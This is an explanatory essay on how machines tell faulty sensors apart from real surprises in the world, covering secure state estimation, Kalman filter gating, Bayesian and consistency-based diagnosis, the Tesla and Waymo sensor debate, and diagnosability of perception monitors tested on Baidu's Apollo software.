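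Failing the test means that some faults can't be traced, though others may be. For example, if Q had read 0, 3, 6 and 9 metres, its readings would imply a speed of 3 m/s, while P and the speed sensor both implied 2 m/s. If only one sensor is faulty, it must be Q.

Checking the rule takes a lot of computation for large systems, because the number of sensor combinations roughly doubles with each sensor added. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) showed that the best recovery method is to find the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the data, but in general this search also becomes impractical as sensors are added. The paper proposed a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of bad sensors, but it can't always correct as many faults. *Secure State Estimation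 against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) later extended the theory to noisy sensors, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extended it to a class of nonlinear systems.

### How a model of motion replaces sensors

The cart's speed sensor could reveal that Q was drifting only because the software modeled how speed and position are related. Such a model of motion partly replaces extra hardware.

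A model can greatly reduce the number of sensors needed, because it links successive snapshots. From a single snapshot, recovering *n* numbers despite *s* faults takes at least *n* + 2*s* sensors, because *n* must remain after 2*s* are removed. Fawzi and colleagues proved that with *n* snapshots in a row, 2*s* + 1 sensors are enough for almost all linear systems, and that further snapshots don't raise the number of correctable faults. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions make six numbers, so protecting against one fault would take eight sensors without a model and perhaps only three with a model.

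But "almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, and real machines are often among the exceptions. The cart has three sensors and can't correct even a constant offset in one of them. Exceptions like this arise when a sensor doesn't measure part of the state, as a speed sensor doesn't measure position.

A model also helps only as far as it limits what the world can do. Suppose the cart has a single position sensor, which reads 0, 2, 4, 16 and 18 metres. An undisturbed cart would have been at 6 and 8 metres for the last two readings. If the readings are right, something sped the cart up by 10 m/s and slowed it down again a second later. If the motor and brakes can change its speed by only 1 m/s each second and nothing else can touch it, the sensor is wrong. If another cart might have hit it, the jump could be real. A sensor that drifts by a few centimetres a second stays within the limits,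 so this model would never reveal the fault.

*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) deals with systems in which *r* inputs, such as motor commands, and *s* sensors are corrupted. The system must then be strongly observable, which means that the readings determine the state even when some inputs are unknown. This must hold for any choice of 2*r* unknown inputs and after the removal of any 2*s* sensors. Of these results, this one is the closest to the problem of separating faults from real events, because a gust of wind or a shove can enter the equations in the same way as a corrupted motor command. The condition is stricter than the one for sensor faults alone, so designers who want a machine to allow for real surprises may need more sensors, or better-placed ones.

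Guo, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Nonlinear Unknown Input and State Estimation Algorithm in Mobile Robots*, turned the idea into a working algorithm. It predicts a robot's next state from the planned commands and compares the prediction with readings from a set of reference sensors. It attributes any discrepancy to the wheels or motors, corrects the state estimate, and only then checks the remaining sensors against that estimate. If a robot slipped on a wet floor, the algorithm would correct its estimated position instead of reporting its sensors as faulty. But the algorithm assumes that the reference sensors are uncorrupted, and they must register every kind of motor error it is meant to estimate. Software can compare several assumptions about which parts are sound, because the algorithm computes a likelihood for each, but at least one of them has to be true.

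### Different causes need different traces

Fawzi and colleagues point out that nobody can recover the state if two different states, each with few enough corrupted sensors, explain the same data. The same logic applies to causes. Each cause can produce a certain set of residual patterns over time, depending on its size and when it starts. Two causes are isolable, meaning software can tell which occurred, only if they leave different patterns. With noisy sensors, the difference must also be larger than the noise.

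For example, a lander descending at 50 m/s might compare its rangefinder reading with an inertial estimate of its height. The table gives the residual that each of three possible causes would produce.

| Seconds after onset | Ground drops by 3 km | Rangefinder freezes | Rangefinder gains a 3 km offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 m | 0 m | 3,000 m |
| 10 | 3,000 m | 500 m | 3,000 m |
| 20 | 3,000 m | 1,000 m | 3,000 m |

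A frozen rangefinder can be told apart from a drop in the ground. It repeats its last value while the lander sinks, so the residual grows steadily, whereas the drop produces a single step. The frozen readings also lack the small scatter of a healthy sensor.

The software cannot distinguish the drop from the offset using these residuals, however long it waits. ispace's lander faced roughly this choice at the crater rim. A real crater wall slopes, so a change spread over many readings might have been a clue, but for a clean step the lander needs more information. A second rangefinder's reading would also jump if the ground had dropped, and a terrain map would show where to expect the jump. In some cases, a deliberate manoeuvre can also distinguish a drop from an offset.

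Engineers can look for such pairs at the design stage by listing the possible causes and the residual pattern each would leave. They can do this for whole perception systems with diagnostic graphs, which link possible failures to the checks that would expose them. If a real event and a fault share a pattern, the designers have to add a sensor or a map, or choose a response that is safe in both cases, because a better algorithm won't help.

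### When all the sensors are wrong together

The voting rules assume a limit on how many sensors are wrong at once, and a common cause can break that limit. If each of three sensors fails independently on one trip in 1,000, two or more will fail on about three trips in a million. A shared cause that disables all three on one trip in 10,000 would add 100 trips in a million, over thirty times as many, and a fourth copy of the sensor would not reduce that number.

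A Tesla has eight cameras, but if fog hides a stopped lorry from all those that face it, their readings will all indicate a clear road. A vote among the cameras can't show whether fog or a sensor fault is responsible, because it only counts readings. Mud on one lens is much easier to detect, because readings from the neighbouring cameras can still differ from that camera's.

Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, has shown recordings of both kinds. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image showed almost nothing while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, a car caught a tree branch that its wipers couldn't remove, and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. More cameras might have been enough for the branch, but not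 for the dust.

Different types of sensor can also fail from a common cause. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has pointed out that snow, rain and dust scatter lidar pulses, so heavy weather can impair lidar and cameras together. Such weather affects radar less and doesn't affect a stored map at all. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's maps as a further input that is especially useful in poor visibility. Maps can be wrong for other reasons, for instance when roadworks have moved a lane.

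Shared software can undo the benefit of separate hardware. If one program processes the images from every camera, a bug in it can corrupt them all. Waymo's cars process each type of sensor data separately and then merge it into a single picture of the road, so a mistake after the merge affects every later step. The company adds what it calls an independent validation layer, which checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. That would catch a path through a known obstacle. But if the layer gets its obstacles from the same merged picture, it can't catch a path through an obstacle missing from that picture.

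Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, tried to keep its sensor channels separate. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering reported in 2021 that Mobileye merged only the radar and lidar data, compared the result with the camera data, and ran the camera data through two different algorithms. This design preserves disagreements that early merging can hide.

Even two different algorithms can share a blind spot if they were trained on the same data. For example, both may mistake fresh tar for an obstacle. Lidar might help there by showing that the patch is flat, but a lidar network trained on recordings from the same drives will have missed the same rare scenes. In *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, a German comparison of camera-only cars and cars with mixed sensors, Weißenberg (2026) found that neither kind reliably recognises exceptional scenes. Gaps in training data would explain this, but so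 could other weaknesses in the software.

### Why spoofing is harder than random failure

The theorems about corrupted sensors come from security research, where the errors are deliberate. Shoukry and Tabuada cite researchers who showed how to falsify the speed measurements of an anti-lock braking system so that the driver loses control. Feeding a machine false signals like these is called spoofing.

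If two of four sensors fail independently and at random, they might read 27 and 34 while the two healthy sensors both read 20. The two that agree are probably right, even though it takes five sensors to guarantee that two faults can be identified. An attacker would make both faulty sensors read 30, producing the tie from the proof. Without an attacker, such a tie would be very unlikely unless the two faults had a common cause.

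Fawzi and colleagues therefore do not assume that attacks are small or follow a known probability distribution, though engineers often make these assumptions about natural disturbances. An attacker who knows the machine's model can also add an error that grows slowly enough to look like ordinary motion. The 2*s* rule's guarantee holds only if the attacker can reach no more than *s* sensors. Two satellite receivers that pick up the same false signal cannot expose each other's error.

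Designers concerned only with random breakdowns can often use fewer sensors than the rule requires. If spoofing is a concern, they need the full number and have to make sure that one attack can't affect too many of them.

### Does a second kind of sensor help or confuse?

Tesla and Waymo disagree in public about whether a car should carry different types of sensor. In April 2021, shortly before Tesla began removing radar, Musk asked in a post quoted by InsideEVs, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered that vision was much more precise. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, argued that the camera data had become so much better than the radar data that radar was no longer especially useful.

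In August 2025 Musk extended the argument to lidar and called the problem "sensor contention". Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes him as writing that "this sensor ambiguity causes increased, not decreased, risk". It also reproduces private messages from May 2021, in which Musk wrote that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone but that no such radar existed. The article's title overstates the contradiction. Musk's position in 2021 was that a poor radar makes a good camera system worse, which is compatible with wanting a better radar. The messages are harder to reconcile with his later claim about lidar and radar in general.

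Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, replied that the issue "isn't a binary disagreement between two sensors", because combining them gives a better estimate than either could alone. A calculation shows when each man is right. Suppose a camera measures distance with a typical error of 2 metres and a radar with a typical error of 4 metres. If the errors are independent and the software weights the two sensors correctly, the combined error is about 1.8 metres, so adding the radar helps even though it is less accurate. If the software wrongly treats the radar as accurate to 1 metre, the combined error rises to about 3.2 metres, which is worse than using the camera alone.

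When one sensor reports a pedestrian and another reports nothing, the answer to Musk's question depends on the conditions, and averaging doesn't help. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian at a given spot is one in 1,000, and the lidar detects 99% of pedestrians and reports a false one 0.1% of the time. If the lidar reports a pedestrian and the camera detects nobody, the chance that someone is there is about 1% in good light, when the camera misses only 1% of pedestrians. In glare that makes the camera miss 90%, the chance is about 47%, and the car should brake.

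Without the lidar, the same car in the same glare has only an empty image, so its estimate stays close to one in 1,000 and it drives on. Removing the lidar ends the disagreement between the sensors, but the camera still can't see through the glare, and the car has lost the evidence that would have revealed the problem. The crashes in NHTSA's FSD investigation fit this description.

Dolgov argues more broadly that the types of sensor are "not backups to each other", because each measures something that the others measure badly or not at all. He said this in a talk in the summer of 2026, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes at length. He concedes that more sensors add complexity and that humans manage to drive with just their eyes. He considers cameras a reasonable choice for matching or assisting human drivers, but he thinks a system that aims to be far safer than a human reaches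 its limit too early with cameras alone.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, rejects that. "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem," he told a conference in January 2026, according to New India Abroad (2026). He argued that the cameras already capture enough information and that the difficulty is extracting it. He may well be right about clear days, when a better network can find a pedestrian that a worse one overlooks, but no network can find a pedestrian in an image where glare or dust has wiped out every trace of them. The factual question between the two companies is how often this happens, and whether a camera-only car can notice it in time and slow down.

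Neither Tesla's nor Waymo's driving record shows how much sensors other than cameras contribute. DSHR's Blog (2026) recounts that on an earnings call in 2026, Tesla's Elluswamy cited 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" as support for using cameras alone. Tesla decides what counts as notable. Even taken at face value, no incidents in 380,000 miles is statistically compatible with a true rate of one every 127,000 miles. Waymo has far more evidence. According to its own safety report, its cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers would be expected to have. But Waymo's cars also differ from Tesla's in their maps, their software and the streets they drive on. Measuring what the sensors contribute would require retraining one system to use cameras alone, then driving both versions through the same glare and dust.

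## How do engineers trace a surprising reading to its cause?

A machine's readings may contain enough information to identify the cause of a surprise, but its software still has to extract that information. Many machines start with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the state and its uncertainty. The filter produces a residual for every reading, so engineers can check for surprises with almost no extra computation.

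### Predicting and correcting

A Kalman filter alternates between a prediction and a correction. Suppose a lander is descending at 50 m/s over level ground, and the filter last put its height at 5,050 metres. One second later, the prediction step lowers the estimate to 5,000 metres. It also widens the margin of error, because the engines never push exactly as commanded. The prediction now has a typical error, or standard deviation, of 80 metres.

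The rangefinder, which has a typical error of 60 metres, then reports 5,050 metres, so the residual is 50 metres. To check whether 50 metres is unusual, the filter calculates how much the residual should vary when nothing is wrong. The variances of independent errors add, so the expected variance is 80² + 60² = 10,000, and the standard deviation is 100 metres. The residual is half of that, which is ordinary.

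The correction step moves the estimate towards the reading by a fraction called the Kalman gain, which here equals the prediction's share of the total variance, 6,400/10,000 = 0.64. The estimate rises by 32 metres to 5,032, and its typical error falls to 48 metres, less than that of the prediction or the rangefinder alone. A noisier rangefinder would lower the gain, and a less certain prediction would raise it.

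Real machines track many quantities at once, so the same steps use matrices. If *P* is the uncertainty of the predicted state, *C* describes what each sensor measures and *R* is the sensor noise, the expected spread of the residuals is *S* = *CPC*ᵀ + *R* and the gain is *PC*ᵀ*S*⁻¹. The method is exact only if the equations are linear. A common variant, the extended Kalman filter, approximates curved relationships with straight lines near the current estimate. Gammelli and colleagues warn that it can diverge if that estimate is far from the truth. A large residual may then come from the approximation rather than from a faulty sensor or something unusual in the world.

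### Testing whether a residual is ordinary

If a filter with a gain of 0.64 accepted every reading, a sudden 3 km jump in the rangefinder's reading would move the estimate by 1.9 km in one step. Engineers therefore often add a test, called a gate, that a reading must pass before the filter uses it to correct the estimate.

The test divides the squared residual by its expected variance. If the filter's model is right and the noise follows a bell curve, this score follows a chi-squared distribution. For a single measured quantity, 99.9% of scores fall below 10.828, according to LibreTexts' *Table of Chi-square critical values*. A 3 km residual with a standard deviation of 0.1 km scores (3/0.1)² = 900, so the gate rejects the reading. In this example, it would reject any residual larger than about 330 metres.

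A healthy sensor also fails this test once in 1,000 readings. At ten readings a second, that means a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Losing one reading does little harm, because the next arrives a tenth of a second later. Rejecting readings becomes dangerous when the same cause makes every later reading fail too, as happened to ispace's lander.

When a sensor reports several quantities, engineers compute one combined score, *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*, and use a higher threshold. For a radar that measures distance and direction, the 99% threshold is about 9.21, compared with 6.64 for one quantity.

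Gating also distorts a common check in which engineers average the scores over time and expect an average of 1 per measured quantity. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the expected average is lower if only accepted readings are included, because the gate has removed the largest scores. With one quantity and a 99% gate, a perfectly tuned filter averages about 0.92. An engineer who took this to mean that the noise setting was too high might lower it, which would tighten the gate and reject more readings. The paper's remedy is to compare the average with the corrected value instead of 1.

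The score of 900 shows only that the reading is not ordinary. A broken rangefinder or a 3 km drop in the ground would produce the same score, and the test cannot distinguish them because its only hypothesis is that everything is normal. If the software discards every reading that fails the test, its designers have in effect assumed that all large surprises are sensor faults.

### Comparing the possible causes

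Software can use Bayes' rule to compare possible causes of a reading. For each cause, it multiplies how likely the cause was beforehand (its prior) by how likely the reading would be if that cause were present. The ratio of any two products gives the odds of one cause against the other.

As an invented example, suppose the designers think that a sensor fault begins at one reading in 10,000 and a large step in the terrain at one in 1,000. A broken rangefinder could be wrong by any amount within a 20 km range, so its probability is spread evenly at 1/20 = 0.05 per km. Terrain steps fall within a 5 km range, which gives 1/5 = 0.2 per km.

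| Cause | Prior | Density at a 3 km surprise (per km) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.9989 | about 10⁻¹⁹⁵ | about 10⁻¹⁹⁵ |
| Sensor fault | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.000005 |
| Terrain step | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

The odds are 40 to 1 that the ground dropped, a probability of about 98%. The prior favors the terrain explanation by a factor of ten, and its narrower range favors it by another factor of four.

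If the designers leave terrain out of the table, the same reading makes a fault practically certain. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed causes, and ordinary noise can't explain a surprise of 30 standard deviations, so nearly all the probability goes to the fault, even if a fault explains the reading poorly.

The answer also depends heavily on the priors. Over a plain where terrain steps of this size occur in one reading in a million, the odds become 25 to 1 in favor of a fault. Even with the original priors, a map that predicted a drop of 2.9 to 3.1 km would raise the density for terrain to 5 per km and make the odds 1,000 to 1 in favor of terrain.

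Later readings help engineers tell possible causes apart only if those causes predict different readings. They can therefore reveal that a rangefinder is frozen, but not that it has a constant offset.

### Adjusting the filter instead of dropping the reading

Engineers can also keep a doubtful sensor but give its readings less weight by raising the noise that the filter assumes for that sensor. If the rangefinder's assumed error rises from 60 to 600 metres, the gain falls from 0.64 to about 0.02, and a reading 3 km from the predicted value moves the estimate by about 50 metres instead of 1.9 km.

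This works well in poor viewing conditions. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, rain makes a car's camera measurements sometimes fail the gate while the radar stays normal. The software raises the noise level it assumes for the camera and relies more on the radar. When the rain stops, the camera's residuals return to normal and its weight recovers, without anyone having to declare the camera broken or decide when to switch it back on.

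If the reading is correct, however, raising the sensor's noise setting makes the filter partly ignore good data. Raising the filter's other noise setting, which describes how unpredictably the state can change, makes it rely more on the reading. If the prediction's typical error rises from 80 metres to 3 km, the gain climbs to almost 1 and the estimate follows the rangefinder. Choosing which setting to raise therefore means deciding whether the sensor or the prediction is wrong. Some designs avoid this choice. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025) describes a system that locates moving devices by radio. It rejects readings that score above the 99% threshold, and when the average score drifts, it multiplies both noise settings by the same factor, between 0.5 and 2. This keeps the filter's error margins realistic but does not identify the cause.

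The filter can estimate a steady sensor error directly. Engineers add the sensor's bias to the filter's unknowns and let it change slowly between steps. Gammelli and colleagues describe a camera and a lidar whose alignment drifts over weeks as temperatures change. The filter treats the misalignment as six more numbers to estimate and corrects it by matching points that both sensors detect. Without those extra unknowns, the drift would cause errors in the vehicle's estimated position.

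An extra unknown in a filter can describe the world instead of the instrument. A rangefinder's reading is roughly the lander's altitude above a fixed level, minus the elevation of the ground, plus any instrument bias. If the reading jumps by 3 km, a filter with an unknown bias can explain it by an instrument that reads 3 km too high, while a filter with an unknown ground elevation can explain it by ground that is 3 km lower. Both explanations fit the reading equally well, provided each unknown is allowed to change that quickly, but the resulting heights above the ground differ by 3 km. The designers determine which explanation the filter uses when they choose which unknown to add.

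### Running one filter for each explanation

Engineers can test several explanations for a surprising reading at once with a multiple-model method, which runs a separate filter for each explanation. One filter models a system in which everything works, another a frozen rangefinder, and another a drop in the ground. Each filter predicts the next reading, and Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the filters that predict most accurately.

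The robot monitor in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) runs several filters, each of which relies on a different set of sensors and estimates the errors in the others. At every step, the software selects the most likely filter and uses a chi-squared test to check whether its estimated sensor errors are larger than noise would produce. It raises a sensor alarm only after enough positive tests, then tests each suspect sensor separately to find the source. Waiting for several positives reduces false alarms but delays true ones.

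Like a single table of causes, the list of filters may be incomplete. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, measured the effect of this in a simulation of two connected water tanks. The listed faults were a leak from either tank and a leak between them. In 20% of the trials, the true fault was not on the list. Plain Bayesian updating misdiagnosed all of these as listed faults, so its failure rate settled at 20%.

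Kong and colleagues added a chi-squared test that can reject each explanation by itself if its residuals are too large or too small for the assumed noise. This cut failures to about 4%. The true fault is on the list in 80% of trials, and a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects it in 5% of those, which is 4% of all trials. They then changed what happens when the test rejects every explanation. The method now resets the explanations to equal probability and keeps collecting readings, instead of concluding at once that the fault is unknown. It returns "none of these" only if no explanation reaches 95% probability by the end of the run. With both additions, failures fell towards zero as the method used longer stretches of data.

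The rejection test works only if the unlisted cause produces readings that no listed cause can explain. For example, if the list includes a constant sensor offset, the test can't reveal an unlisted drop in the ground that produces the same readings. So designers still have to think of the real events that resemble each fault on their list.

Even a complete list of possible faults may not be enough. In a second simulation, of a satellite orbiting Mars, the possible faults were weakened torques about each of three axes. When the method used only data from normal operation, it failed in more than 45% of trials, even with long stretches of data, because the routine steering commands did too little to reveal the differences between the faults.

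### Diagnosis from contradictions

Consistency-based diagnosis uses logic instead of probabilities. The software assumes that every component works, derives what the readings should be, and looks for contradictions with the actual readings. Each contradiction means that at least one of the components involved is faulty. A diagnosis is a set of faulty components that would account for every contradiction, and engineers usually prefer the smallest set.

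Suppose a robot has three sonars with an infrared rangefinder above each one. One power supply feeds the sonars and another feeds the infrared sensors. If everything works, the two sensors in each pair should report the same distance. If the left pair disagrees, the fault could lie in the left sonar, the left infrared sensor or either power supply. If the middle and right pairs disagree too, one failed power supply would explain all three contradictions, while blaming individual sensors would require three separate faults.

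The method requires only a record of which components each reading depends on, not prior probabilities or a description of how a broken sonar behaves. But it can identify a cause only if the designers have listed it as something that can fail. In front of a glass wall, the sonars would measure the distance to the glass, while the infrared light would pass through to whatever was behind it. All three pairs would disagree, and the method would diagnose a failed power supply even though every component worked. To avoid this, designers have to include "the object ahead reflects infrared light" as an assumption that can be false, alongside "the power supply works".

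### How faults develop over time

How a reading changes is often better evidence of its cause than a single residual. *Detection of Faulty Sensors Based on a Dynamic Bayesian Network* (2026) gives formulas for several common patterns. The table adapts them to the fault term *f*, adds sensor dropout, and pairs each pattern with a real event that can produce a similar one.

| Pattern | Fault term *f* | Real event that looks similar | Evidence that can separate them |
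|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Frozen value minus the healthy reading | An aircraft holds its altitude | Scatter much smaller than the sensor's normal noise |
| Drifting | *a*(*t* − *t*₀), growing from time *t*₀ at rate *a* | An aircraft climbs steadily | A second altitude source that stays level |
| Spiking | Large for one reading, then zero | A bird crosses a rangefinder's beam | A camera image from the same instant |
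| Dropped to zero | Minus the healthy reading | A wheel stops turning | The other wheels and an accelerometer |
| Offset | A constant | The ground drops at a crater rim | A terrain map |

Some dropouts leave no reading at all, as when a working satellite receiver loses its signal in a tunnel. The 2026 paper also classifies crosstalk, in which an ultrasonic sensor picks up an extra echo from a wall, as a fault, though one could equally call it a limit of a working sensor.

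Stuck and drifting sensors are the hardest to detect, because each value they report can be plausible. Khalastchi, Kalech and Rokach (2013) singled out these two patterns in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Autonomous Systems*, and *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of drone anomalies, still lists them as particularly challenging.

Spikes are easier to detect, and software usually handles them by ignoring any jump that lasts for only one reading. This removes most electrical glitches, but also any real object that the sensor picked up only once. Waiting for another reading takes a tenth of a second at ten readings per second, and a car at 100 km/h travels almost 3 metres in that time.

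### Tests on robots and drones

*Detecting Anomalies in Unmanned Vehicles Using the Mahalanobis Distance* (Lin, Khalastchi and Kaminka, 2010) shows how much the pattern of readings matters. It uses data from commercial drones to measure how far each set of readings lies from those of a normal flight. The Mahalanobis distance is the square root of the score used in the Kalman test, but here the readings are measured against a recording instead of a prediction.

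In one flight, a sensor's output fell rapidly to zero. The method flagged 59 of the 64 time steps affected, with false alarms on 0.10% of readings. In another, a sensor froze for about 100 steps, and the method missed the fault completely because the frozen value was normal. When Lin and colleagues used the changes between readings instead of the readings themselves, the method caught the fault, but only just before the sensor began working again.

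The low false-alarm rate depended on comparing two quantities that normally vary together. When the quantities were unrelated, the false-alarm rate in the flight with the falling sensor rose from 0.10% to 60%. Lin and colleagues excluded take-off and landing, which also looked anomalous because the recording was of level flight.

They also tested a vacuum-cleaning robot, this time with real disturbances and healthy sensors. In one run, a string pulled tight and the robot had to drag a loaded cart. In another, a coin stuck to a wheel jolted it every few seconds. The method detected these events too, which makes it a good detector. But it responded to the heavy cart in the same way as it did to a broken sensor on a drone, so its response alone doesn't identify the cause.

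Khalastchi and colleagues developed a method that flags any sensor that seems stuck or drifting, then looks for another sensor that usually varies with it but depends on different hardware. If an altimeter seems to drift upwards and the satellite receiver also shows a climb, the aircraft is probably climbing, and the method treats the altimeter as working. If no such sensor agrees with the altimeter and at least one contradicts it, the method reports a fault. To find the cause, it then checks how many of the sensors that share a component with the altimeter are also suspect.

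| Test | Faults detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory robot, 17 scenarios | 25 of 26 (96%) | 1.3% |
| Flight simulator, 16 flights | All | 2.8% |
| Same flights, without the hardware information | All | Close to 100% |

In the flight simulator, the hardware information prevented many false alarms. Without it, the method reported a fault whenever a pattern looked suspicious, and ordinary climbs and level flight produce such patterns all the time. On the robot, the method missed one fault, which it wrongly ruled out because an independent sensor happened to show the same pattern at the same time. With only 26 faults, all deliberately added, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 80%.

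The method also depends on which sensors it compares. An aircraft's pitch and climb rate normally rise and fall together, but they are different quantities. Khalastchi and colleagues note that if the climb rate falls while the pitch looks normal, the climb indicator may be faulty, or the aircraft may be stalling. Engineers can rule out a stall only by comparing sensors that measure the same quantity.

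*Detection of Faulty Sensors Based on a Dynamic Bayesian Network* measured how much identifying faulty sensors helps a robot complete its task. In its simulations, a robot with 13 sonars had to drive through a doorway. With five sonars stuck, the robot failed in 67% of trials. Failures fell to 7% when the software was told exactly which sonars to ignore, but only to 49% when it had to identify them itself. A second version, which removes the least plausible sonars, failed in 4.2% of trials even with no faults, presumably because it discarded a healthy sonar.

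The same study then tested the robot with a second robot in the doorway. The first robot failed in 30% of trials with the fault detector and one of the tested networks, compared with 39% for the basic controller. The paper says sensor information in such a setting may be "temporarily incorrect", but a sonar that detects a moving robot is working correctly. Slowing both robots and making the second one back away reduced failures to 10%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing how the robots moved rather than from removing sonars.

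### Adding real events to the list of causes

More recent research has begun to include events in the world among the possible causes of a surprising reading. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) looks for chipped drone propellers, a physical problem that healthy sensors measure correctly. It uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how well "healthy propeller" and "damaged propeller" each predict the readings, much as Bayes' rule does but without priors. In the main comparison, this method detected 80% of the damage with a false-alarm rate of 20.4%, versus 55.1% for an older method that accumulates small deviations. Detecting 95% of the damage raised the new method's false-alarm rate to 69.4%. The paper describes 20.4% as acceptable for a monitor because missing damage is worse than a false alarm. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts an inspection after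 landing, but it would be far too high if every alarm grounded the drone.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison of causes to cameras. The software runs a set of checks on the robot's perception and works out what the results would have been under each possible cause. It then raises the probability of the causes that match the actual results. In a test with a space robot that navigates by camera, the possible causes were sensor damage, a poor view and a moving scene. Han and colleagues call all three faults, but only the damage is a sensor fault, and the moving scene is a real change in the world. The method needs no duplicate sensors, but its designers must be able to predict how each cause would affect the checks.

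## Can a perception system notice its own failures?

A pressure gauge at the bottom of a water tank is easy to check. Three metres of water add about 29 kilopascals, so software can calculate the expected reading and compare it with the real one. No such equation exists for a camera, because predicting its next image pixel by pixel would require the shape, position, colour and lighting of everything in view, which is more than a car's perception system works out.

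Engineers therefore mostly check what neural networks produce from the image, such as a list of obstacles with a position and a label for each. By then the data have passed through a chain of modules, programs that each do one job and pass on the result. One module may find obstacles in the camera image, and the next may merge them with those from the lidar. Han and colleagues point out that a fault early in the chain spreads to the later stages. If the first module misses a cyclist, the car may hit her even if every later module works correctly.

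*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys monitors that check a robot's perception system while it runs. Some look for inconsistencies between outputs, some learn from past failures, and others use the perception network's own confidence. Confidence alone can mislead, because networks often give wrong answers with high confidence when the data differ from their training set.

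### Comparing modules with one another

A monitor can compare two lists of obstacles even if it can't predict an image. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, organise such comparisons as tests in a diagnostic graph. The graph lists how each module or its output can fail, and links each test to the failures that could affect its result. The monitor runs the tests and searches for the failures that best explain which tests pass and which fail. These failures include cases where a network runs as designed but misreads an unfamiliar image.

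One of their examples has three modules. The first finds obstacles with lidar, the second finds them with a camera, and the third fuses the two lists into one. One test compares the lidar list with the camera list, and another compares the camera list with the fused list. For now, we assume that a test fails whenever at least one of its two lists is wrong.

| Wrong output | Lidar against camera | Camera against fused list |
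|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail |
| Fused list | Pass | Fail |
| Any two, or all three | Fail | Fail |

The test results identify the wrong output if there is only one, but if up to two may be wrong, two failed tests have four possible explanations, and the monitor can't determine which is correct.

Antonante and colleagues call a graph *κ*-diagnosable if the test results identify every failure whenever there are at most *κ* of them. This requires that no two different sets of up to *κ* failures can produce the same results. The proof of the 2*s* rule for sensors used the same reasoning. In the example, *κ* is 1 if each module and its output are counted as one unit.

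The example also assumes that the fused list can be right when the camera is wrong. If the fusion program just copies the camera and the camera misses a pedestrian, the fused list misses her too, and only the lidar reports her. The first test then fails and the second passes, which in the table means that the lidar is wrong, so the monitor would reject the only correct detection. A third test, between the lidar and the fused list, wouldn't help, because it would fail whether the lidar or the camera was wrong.

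The theory comes from research, begun in the late 1960s, on computers whose processors test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapted it to perception. As with identical sensors, identifying *t* faulty units requires at least 2*t* + 1 units. At least *t* other units must test each one, and groups of units must also have enough testers outside the group.

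Five processors can be enough to identify two faults, but not if they are arranged in a ring where each tests only the next. Each processor then has only one tester, so if processor 1 is faulty and wrongly passes processor 2, no other processor checks whether processor 2 is also faulty. Correct identification is therefore guaranteed only if at most one processor is faulty.

A monitor can add tests by comparing outputs over time. If a pedestrian is on every detector's list in one frame and on none in the next, the lists agree within each frame, but a test between the frames fails. Antonante and colleagues proved that combining frames never lowers *κ* and can raise it. However, a camera output that is wrong in two frames counts as two failures. Comparing frames also doesn't help if the detectors never pick up the pedestrian, because their lists stay consistent.

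### Tests on Baidu's driving software

Antonante and colleagues tested the method in a simulator on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The simulated car had separate modules for detecting obstacles with lidar, camera and radar, and a fourth module that merged their results. Every 0.3 seconds, the monitor compared six pairs of outputs to check whether they agreed on the number of obstacles, their positions to within 2.5 metres, and their labels. The scenarios included an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road.

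The study compared several ways of interpreting the test results. In the table, isolation accuracy is the share of 16 possible failures that the monitor correctly marked as present or absent. Detection accuracy is how often it correctly indicated whether anything was wrong.

| Method | Isolation accuracy | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blame everything that a failed test covers | 84.9% | 89.1% |
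| Blame the module that designers rank as less reliable | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Find the smallest set of failures that explains the results | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Find the most probable set of failures | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The probabilistic method was best at isolation, but across 165 test samples it beat the simple ranking by only 24 judgements out of 2,640. It was worse at detection because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. Its recall, the share of real failures that it caught, was 67%. The accuracy figure is higher because it also counts failures that were absent and that the monitor correctly did not report.

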